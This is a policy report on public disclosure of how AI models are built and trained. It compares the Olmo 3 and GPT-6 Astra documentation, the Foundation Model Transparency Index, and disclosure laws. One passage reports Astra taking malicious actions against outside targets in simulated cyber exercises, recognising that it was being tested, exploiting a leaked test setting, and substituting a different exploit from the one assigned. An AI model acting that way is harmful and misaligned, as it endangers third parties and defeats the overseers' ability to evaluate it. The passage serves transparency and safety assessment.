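# Mandatory Public Reporting of AI Model Design and Training, and Its Effect on Independent Assessment

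## How a model is built, and who examines it from outside

Mandatory public reporting of AI model design and training requires developers to publish information about how they built their models. It applies mainly to general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which learn from broad data and can serve many tasks. For example, the model behind a chatbot can also summarise a contract or write software. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California already impose such duties, and further bills would extend them. Depending on the law, a report may describe where the training data came from, how the training worked, or what decisions the developer made during the process. One purpose is to help independent assessors, who are people or bodies outside the developer that examine its model or its claims.

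Such a report could cover what happens during development, above all the design decisions. A design decision is a choice between workable alternatives in building, training or testing a model, and the reason for it. Most leading developers keep theirs private, so the stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence, and the institute released the data, code, training logs, and intermediate and finished models. Olmo 3 is small by the standards of the big companies, and their methods surely differ in detail, but the stages are much the same.

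### Collecting and filtering data

The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and any language other than English removed about 85% of them. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Software then sorted the pages by topic and quality, and the team repeated the best ones up to seven times. The team set the proportion of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixtures and calculating which mixture should score best. That mixture gave much more weight to science and software. The finished model did better than its predecessor in those subjects and slightly worse in general knowledge.

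The team needed a rule for handling personal data in its collection of PDF files. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement is clearly unfit for training. The team therefore asked of each type of document, "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" This test removed 4.9% of the files.

For the Swiss model Apertus, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) chose differently, gathering text in 1,811 languages. They also applied opt-outs retroactively. If a site's robots.txt file (the standard notice telling crawlers what they may fetch) excluded AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed that site's pages from older crawls too. Whether to filter for quality is also debatable. In the experiments of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model reached its lowest prediction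 error on the unfiltered web pool, although the unfiltered pool beat the filtered sets only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

Companies record these choices internally in filter code, lists of blocked sites, results of the small trial runs, and notes on rejected sources.

### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. For example, it should learn to rate "Paris" as a likely continuation of "The capital of France is". Training corrects the model's predictions by slightly changing its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024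 graphics processors, out of the 56 days the team counted from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning model.

The main decisions in pre-training concern the size of the model, the length of the run and what the training should reward. The Apertus team changed what the training rewards by using a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the prediction exercise so that the model cannot memorize whole passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of texts repeated 128 times in training. The records of pre-training are configuration files, logs of the prediction error, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run.

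### Generating synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data generated by another model. Olmo 3 was trained on most of its synthetic data in a stage of 100 billion tokens after pre-training. For one set, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 practice problems that accompany MATH, a well-known mathematics test, then added solutions. In a trial run, this set raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The gain may well reflect better mathematical ability, but an assessor who knows about this training will put less weight on MATH and look for another test.

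Licences also affected the choice of data. An existing set of rewritten mathematics pages worked well in trials but had licence restrictions, because its makers had used Meta's Llama models to write it. The Olmo team made its own version with Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

A third decision was how much of each subject to include. A mixture heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. The mixture the team finally used scored 57.3 and 77.4. The team had to decide which lower score mattered less, and the evidence for that decision is in the scores of the rejected mixtures, which appear alongside the prompts and the names of the models that generated the data.

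### Post-training with a reward signal

Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves, using examples, human ratings or automatic scoring. Olmo 3's reasoning version was first trained to imitate about 2.25 million worked examples. Many contained reasoning text (also called chain of thought), the intermediate working a model writes before its answer. This text came largely from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team filtered out examples with unclear licences or wrong answers. It also filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, a judgement about values that is listed among routine cleaning steps.

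After a stage of learning from pairs of better and worse answers came reinforcement learning, which depends on a reward signal: the score that tells a model in training which of its outputs to repeat. The model writes a group of *G* answers to one question, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*. The training then uses the difference between that reward and the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

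Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less so.

To set the rewards for training Olmo 3, the team compared mathematics answers with known solutions and ran tests on code. Open-ended conversation has no known solution, so the team used Qwen3 to grade the answers between 0 and 1. Olmo 3 therefore learned to give the kinds of answers that Qwen3 grades highly.

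The length of this stage also affected the results. After the first release, the team extended the run from 750 steps to about 2,300. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped because it had run out of computing capacity, although performance was still rising. An outsider could learn most of this from the code that computes the reward, the instructions to the grading model and the reward curves, but not why the team stopped.

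### Writing the specification and the system prompt

A model specification is a developer's published description of how it wants its models to behave. For example, the developer might want a model to set out the main positions on a contested political question without taking sides. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes every conversation and might specify the model's name and tone. Developers can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model, so the useful record is its version history.

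Apertus is a better example than Olmo 3 here, since its developers published both their charter and the chatbot's system prompt in the first technical report. In *Apertus 1.5*, which covers the next version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) count "open values" as part of openness, alongside weights, data, code and training recipes. They also disclose that the 8-billion-parameter model went through a final training stage devoted to the charter, while the 70-billion-parameter model was released without that stage, a difference readers could not learn from the charter alone.

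### Testing and release

Test results depend on choices that are seldom reported with the scores. The Olmo team set the same maximum answer length for every reasoning model, while acknowledging that some competitors would probably do better with a higher limit. It also set aside four tests during development, to guard against tuning the model to the tests used to evaluate it.

Train-test overlap is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues searched for it in the later training data, reasoning that models memorise most near the end of training, and found complete test sets inside widely used public datasets.

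When developers release a model, they decide which version goes out, who gets it and on what terms. Anyone who agrees to an acceptable-use policy can download Apertus 1.5. Before release, its developers tested by hand whether it would help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and other harms. Developers usually summarise their tests in a model card, which describes a model at release, or a system card, which covers the model with its safeguards. They keep the full results internal, along with any sign-off memos and objections from staff.

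### Three audiences, and two reasons to publish

A report can address the public, a regulator or the business customers who build on a model, and the AI Act provides for a separate document in each case. The public document tends to be the least detailed because competitors can read it too. One example is the public summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires. A regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence. Business customers want to know what affects their own product, such as which languages a model handles and where it fails.

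Customers may also value openness for its own sake. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) describes two users of Apertus, a translation service for government documents in the canton of Ticino and Bajour, a newsroom in Basel. "With Apertus, we know what we're building on," says Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour. CSCS doesn't mention whether Bajour checked the training data, but the newsroom seems to have been reassured that anyone could check it.

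Commercial pressure can produce disclosure without any law. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the top three all sell mainly to businesses. But a company that publishes voluntarily can also stop. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Disclosure also varied widely between companies, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. A legal duty sets a minimum for all of them and lets an authority penalise a company that falls short, although a company can meet a loosely worded duty by disclosing very little.

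### Four kinds of assessor

When a developer publishes nothing, what an assessor can see depends on how they got access. A regulator's staff can demand documents if a statute gives them the power; otherwise they see no more than anyone else. Even with that power, they have to know what to ask for, and it is hard to request the results of a rejected data mixture without knowing that the developer tried it.

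An auditor, whether licensed by a public authority or just hired, may read a developer's internal records within the limits of a contract. Outsiders usually see only the auditor's conclusion. The developer often pays for the audit, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes an appendix on the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives. Access to the data itself is rare. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of the 13 companies in the index to grant it to outside bodies such as auditors.

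Some developers invite evaluators to test a model before release. The evaluators see how the model behaves and whatever the staff choose to tell them, and they depend on the developer's goodwill to be invited again. Wan and colleagues found that only some of the 13 companies gave third parties access before release.

Researchers and journalists who examine a model without the developer's invitation usually have black-box access, meaning they can only query the model. If the developer has released the weights, they can have white-box access, which lets them inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. Even then, the training history remains hidden. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that weight releases often omit the exact data mixture, the filters, the logs and the rejected sources. A researcher may find that a model refuses to discuss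 a subject but be unable to tell whether the cause is a data filter, the reward signal or a line in the system prompt.

### From a reported fact to an action

A public report improves independent assessment, and makes that assessment matter, in four steps: the developer reports a fact, someone checks it, an assessment changes, and someone acts on the assessment. Each step depends on the one before it. For example, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, so the first step was missing for their models.

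The Olmo team did report overlap, and was able to check its effect by training once with the leaked test material and once without. On DROP, a reading test, the score fell substantially after the removal. But the team had also removed more than 60,000 legitimate practice examples, and losing those may have lowered the score more than losing the leaked answers. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had leaked completely, yet the model scored better without the leaked questions. Ettinger and colleagues point to an explanation from another open project, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. An assessor who had read about the leak but skipped the check would have wrongly discounted the GSM8K score.

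After the check, the assessor can discount the DROP result and keep the GSM8K result. The revised assessment has an effect only if someone acts on it. A company choosing a model to read its documents might run its own trial first, or a regulator might ask for a new test. If neither does, the model stays in use because of its old score, even though the developer disclosed the overlap.

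## What developers already document

Developers published documents about their datasets and models for years before any law required them to. Researchers and companies designed each format for a different purpose, which largely explains its contents. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a finished model, and a system card mainly reports safety tests. Only a fully open release covers most of the development process, because it includes the data and code themselves.

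### Datasheets and model cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, an idea they borrowed from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. Dataset creators answer questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether individuals could be identified from it, and whether those people consented. The answers help users choose a suitable dataset, and Gebru and colleagues also hoped that writing them would make creators reflect on their choices.

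The questions suit a dataset that a small team assembles, such as 10,000 labelled photographs, but are harder to answer for pre-training data from the web. Nobody can say, for example, whether everyone mentioned in billions of web pages agreed to the pages being used. A developer of any size can still answer the questions about filtering and maintenance.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that trained models come with a document called a model card. They worried that average scores hide failures. A face-analysis system, for example, may work well overall but badly for women with darker skin. A model card therefore gives separate results for each group. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical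 considerations, and caveats. The paper includes example cards for two classifiers, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that rates comments for toxicity.

The original model card format allowed developers to leave out details of their training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to publish them, and in that case asked only for a minimum, such as how the data was distributed across groups. The format gives training methods a line under "model details" and has no field for the alternatives a developer rejected. The "intended use" section is also much less informative for a general-purpose model.

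### System cards

Most of a system card concerns dangerous or unwanted behaviour. When OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method from the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety. Many later cards also cover testing at length and how the developer built the model only briefly.

Model cards are now common. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* covers 28 recent models from nine developers and lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 110 words on how the company made the model. That section takes up roughly one page of the PDF, compared with 28 pages for the section on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour by the model.

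The testing sections are detailed, and some of the results are unflattering. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with the model and found that its reasoning text showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

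OpenAI also reports problems with its own tests. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some intermediate versions worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test and explained why. The card's change log also records that the company corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because of a configuration error.

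An assessor can use this material to see which tests are no longer informative, which ones the model probably recognised, and where an outside body disagreed with the developer. They learn much less about what caused the model's behaviour. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73. An outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's description which change reduced the number of flags, or whether it would also help in a different kind of work.

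The Astra card describes its data more briefly than earlier cards did. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, listed the broad sources as the public internet, third-party partners, and users and human trainers. The equivalent sentence in the Astra card mentions only "diverse datasets". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again has a section called "Model Data and Training".

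### Fully open releases

People often call a model open when its developer has released only the weights, which do not show how the model was trained. A fully open release, such as Olmo 3 or Apertus, also includes the training data or the means to rebuild it, the training code, and usually the intermediate checkpoints and logs.

Unlike any form, access to the training data lets outsiders investigate questions that the developer never thought of. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model was trained on a medical article that the journal later retracted. No standard document has a field for that, but someone with the data can search for the article. However, searching trillions of tokens requires computing power and skill that few newsrooms or small regulators have.

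Even complete files leave out some of the reasoning, such as why the Olmo team ended a training run when it did. Open developers therefore also write technical reports, and much of what outsiders know about Olmo 3's design decisions comes from its report.

### GPT-6 Astra and Olmo 3 compared

The table compares the Astra system card with the Olmo 3 report on seven items. For Astra, the closed model, the entries on data and compute are based on the card's section on data and training, and the other entries also draw on its testing sections.

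| Item | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Ettinger and colleagues on Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | "Diverse datasets" | Common Crawl, PDF files and other named sources, with the data available to download |
| Data mix | No proportions | Share of each topic, with results of trial runs and scores of rejected mixtures |
| Filtering | A processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information | Each filter, and the number of web documents left: 252.6 billion, then 38.7 billion, then 9.7 billion after removing duplicates |
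| Origin of synthetic data | No mention of synthetic data | Names of the generating models, including Qwen3, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, with the prompts |
| Reward signals | Penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions; OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning text | Known solutions for mathematics, tests for code, and grades from Qwen3 for open conversation, with the code |
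| Compute | No figure | 1,024 graphics processors for about 47 days, covering pre-training and the two stages after it |
| Train-test overlap | Probable contamination of one cybersecurity test, with an example | A search of the later training data, and training runs with and without leaked test material |

The two documents come closest on train-test overlap. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because the flaws may have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version using only flaws that became public after Astra's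 knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

This warning is useful, and a careful reader would now give the 100% figure little weight. But OpenAI supports it with an example of the model's behaviour, whereas the Olmo team searched the training data itself. Behaviour reveals overlap only when the output shows signs of recall. If Astra had reproduced the right exploit from its training data without such signs, the transcript might have looked like skilled work.

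The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. The Allen Institute is a non-profit with no flagship product to protect, and Olmo 3 is a far less capable model, so its methods are worth less to a competitor or an attacker. OpenAI also wrote its card mainly to report on safety. However, OpenAI has disclosed elsewhere some of what the card's data section omits. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, names Common Crawl as a source and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators of synthetic data.

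### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies more widely, giving each company one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. Wan and colleagues published the third and latest edition in December 2025. Its indicators include 34 on what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, and 30 on the model itself, its tests and its release. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the developer enforces its rules.

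Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. For licensed data, a developer has to name its five largest sources. To earn the point for train-test overlap, a developer has to measure the overlap between its training data and the tests of the model's capabilities, and publish the result.

For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers gathered public information themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They also used AI agents to look for anything they had missed, and manually reviewed every item the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices or disclose more. The process took a year, so the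 models it covers, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, are now old.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. The top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The bottom group of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

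Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies published test results, but often without the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

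Releasing a model's weights does not ensure good documentation. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without. But among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30.

The Index weights every indicator equally, so a company gains as much by disclosing its water use as by describing its data well enough for others to recreate it. None of the 34 indicators on what went into the model covers the alternatives a developer rejected or why it rejected them, so a company could earn all 34 points and still leave its design decisions largely unexplained. Because the score measures how much a company discloses, a false statement could also earn the same point as a true one if nobody outside the company can check it.

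### How much transparency really declined

The average score fell about 17 points, from 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) to about 41 in 2025, partly because the list of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions fell about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Most of the remaining difference comes from four newcomers: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. A smaller part comes from the absence of five companies scored in 2024 but not in 2025.

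The 6 points have more than one cause. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. A company could previously earn points by describing what its model could do, but now it has to disclose which capabilities it specifically optimised in post-training. No company earned the new indicator on train-test overlap. A company that published exactly the same information in both years would probably have lost points. IBM and Writer still raised their scores considerably under the new rules, so the higher standard was achievable.

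Much of the rise in the average score, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, came from asking companies for information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index relied in 2023 on what ten companies had already made public. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and they used these to publish new information relating to 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, Stanford CRFM reports, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Mistral and Anthropic had both taken part in 2024 but did not prepare their own reports in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5, so not preparing a report does not always lower a company's score much.

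Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that withheld something they used to publish. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, although it finished in the top three. Overall, the Index is evidence of a modest decline among the returning companies and of large declines at Mistral and Meta, which lost 29 points. The 17-point figure overstates how much the typical company changed.

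### Why the largest companies score in the middle

Five of the 13 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All five scored in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

The second half of this explanation fits the evidence well. The three companies at the top sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. The four business-focused companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on the indicators about what went into the model. Amazon, the fourth, scored well below the other three, perhaps because a company of its size has less need to reassure its customers with paperwork. The drop in participation also fits, because more companies would presumably have submitted reports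 if a high score won them business.

There is less support for the idea that large companies are avoiding low scores. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. Neither seems to have tried very hard to protect its position. xAI, also a prominent company, scored 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside the Forum but were in the same middle group as its members, so similar scores don't show a shared motive.

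A simpler explanation is that the middling scores are a by-product of what large developers already publish for other reasons. Their safety tests, usage policies and terms of service earn points on the model and its use. They lose points on what went into the model because they withhold details of data and compute. A company could score about 40 this way without considering the Index at all. Wan and colleagues write that the differences between companies mostly reflect how much priority each gives to transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. That does not fit well with an explanation based on a shared incentive.

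The next edition could help decide between the two. If low scores hurt companies, xAI and Midjourney should improve now that they have been publicly ranked last. AI21 Labs improved from a low score of 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but it is a small company that sells to businesses and had more to gain. For many of the topics on which companies disclose least, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure, and they suggest that policymakers consider intervening.

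## What the laws require, item by item

Legislators have acted for two main reasons. One is to let people find out whether a model was trained on their books, photographs or personal data. The EU's training-content summary requirement and California's AB 2013 therefore make developers publish information about training data. The other reason is to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and most of the recent bills in Congress therefore concentrate on safety plans and test results. Training methods and design decisions don't fit neatly into either purpose. Of the rules in the table below, only the EU AI Act makes developers document them, and only regulators can see the documents.

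The last two columns cover U.S. House of Representatives bills that Congress has not passed, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act shares a column with California's SB 53 because New York's legislature amended it to follow SB 53 closely. "Customers" are companies that build the model into their own products.

| Item | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
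|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Public in summary; more detail for the regulator and customers | Public | Not required | Public | Not required |
| Data processing | Public on copyright opt-outs and illegal content; other filtering for the regulator and customers | Public | Not required | Public, as "data governance procedures" | Not required |
| Training methods | Regulator only | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
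| Design choices with reasons | Regulator only | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| What the model is optimised for | Regulator only | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Compute | Regulator only | Not required | Not required | Public | Not required |
| Test results | Regulator only | Not required | Public, for catastrophic risks | Public | Public, for catastrophic risks |
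| Risk framework | Regulator only, for the most capable models; sometimes a public summary | Not required | Public, for large developers | Not required | Public, for large developers |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The summary gives the rough amount of data. For text, the options are under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. It also describes each kind of source, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, developers name their crawlers and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. For synthetic data, they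 name the models that generated it. This is why OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra names three earlier OpenAI models, although the system card doesn't mention synthetic data.

The template's questions about data processing cover only how the developer respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. A developer can complete the form without mentioning quality filters or the share of each topic in the training data. The questions are this limited because the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and gives a copyright holder as its example of a likely reader. A novelist may be able to learn from the summary whether a developer scraped a particular pirate library, but a researcher probably won't learn from it why a model is weak at arithmetic.

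Annex XI of the Act lists what developers must document for regulators, which is much closer to what that researcher needs. Developers must describe their training methods and techniques, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimise for. They must also record where their data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and bias. The list also includes the architecture, number of parameters, compute, training time and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, developers must also provide evaluation results and describe their adversarial testing and alignment work.

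Suppose a commercial developer had to choose, as the Olmo team did, between a data mixture that was better for mathematics and one that was better for general knowledge. Under Annex XI, the AI Office could ask why the developer chose the one it did, provided the developer counted the mixture as a "key" design choice. Readers of the public summary would not learn that there had been a choice.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form combines the requirements of Annexes XI and XII in one document and marks who may see each item. For example, the AI Office receives the number of parameters, while customers receive only a range. In one field, developers describe the main stages of training, the techniques, and what the model is designed to optimise for. In another, called "decision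 rationale", they explain how and why they made the key choices. The form recommends only a few hundred words for each field, which is enough to name the methods and give the main reasons but leaves little room to report how the rejected options performed.

Developers keep the form on file and send it only when the AI Office asks. Under the Code, the AI Office must state the purpose of each request and ask only for what it strictly needs for its task at the time. It therefore has no collection of completed forms to search for patterns across the industry. It must also keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets.

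For models with systemic risk, developers that follow the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report without being asked. The report gives a high-level account of the training method and data, the results of risk assessments, and the model specification. Developers publish summaries of this report and of their risk framework only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

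Annex XII covers what developers must give to customers. Most of it is practical information about the model's intended tasks, licence, input formats and maximum input length. Developers must also tell customers the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated, so customers may learn about filters that the public summary leaves out. They have no right to know about training methods or rewards. A company building a medical chatbot could learn that the developer filtered out low-quality health websites, but not that another model graded the style of answers during training.

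Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from Annexes XI and XII unless the model has systemic risk, but they still have to publish the training-content summary. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free licence, but it does not have to release the data or the training code. The exemption makes sense for Olmo 3, whose developer has published far more than Annex XI requires. But a company that releases its weights and keeps its methods secret can also qualify, and then it does not have to document those methods even for the AI Office.

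### California's two laws

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence. It applies to developers of any size, including a two-person start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model for public use.

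The summary has to cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
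8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The ninth topic comes closest to covering a design decision, because the developer has to give the purpose of any data cleaning. But a sentence such as "we removed duplicates and low-quality text to improve performance" would probably be enough. Developers can answer the question about synthetic data with a yes or no, whereas the EU template requires them to say which models produced it. AB 2013 goes further than the EU template by requiring developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. An assessor could learn a good deal from an honest answer, for example that the developer bought a set of legal documents to improve contract review.

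SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on the same day. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, notes that the law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report safety incidents. The law covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California chose disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

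A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a frontier model, giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and conditions of use. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a risk framework that covers which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, how they protect the model weights and who in the company is responsible.

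SB 53 does not require the report to cover how the developer built the model, so a one-page section on data and training, like the one in the GPT-6 Astra card, is more than the law requires. Developers can publish the required information in a system card, so companies that already wrote system cards had little reason to change the format.

A developer could still end up disclosing training methods indirectly. If its framework treats a training technique as a safety measure, such as filtering virology papers out of the pre-training data, it would have to describe the technique at least in outline. But the developer decides what goes into the framework, so it will disclose such techniques only when it chooses to.

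### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote much of it to match California's SB 53. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same kinds of public document, a risk framework and a report at release, so it adds almost nothing to what SB 53 makes public about how a model was built. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee compliance.

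Illinois now has a frontier law too, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those subjects again concern how a company manages risk, and training data or methods would come up only in passing.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* offers a reason the state laws are so alike. It studied state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Large developers had been publishing risk frameworks and system cards for years, so legislators could make these compulsory with little opposition. Few companies published their training methods or the reasons for their design decisions, so legislators had no common practice to copy.

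### Disclosure laws in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to prepare an explanation of their systems' results, including an overview of the training data as far as technically feasible. High-impact AI includes systems used in areas such as health care, lending and hiring. A government decree requires the companies to post the main points on their websites, excluding trade secrets. These rules cover a general-purpose model only when someone uses it for one of those purposes, so the overview will often describe a product more than the model behind it.

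China's 2023 measures on generative AI require more disclosure to officials than to the public. When officials ask, providers must explain the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules, and how the algorithm works. The labelling rules tell human raters which answers to prefer, so they help determine what the model learns in post-training. No American law or bill in the table covers these rules.

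### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Representative Don Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, whose text dates from March 2026, is the bill that comes closest to requiring reports on how developers build models. Its stated purpose is to inform the public "about the training data and algorithms used in artificial intelligence foundation models". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have a year to write the detailed rules, which would apply 90 days later.

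Developers would have to report the sources of their data, how they collect it, its size and composition, and whether they keep what users type. They would also report computing power, knowledge cutoff, past edits to the model, known limitations and performance on standard tests. Finally, they would explain the model's precautions for risky questions in twelve areas, including medicine, elections, cybersecurity and hiring.

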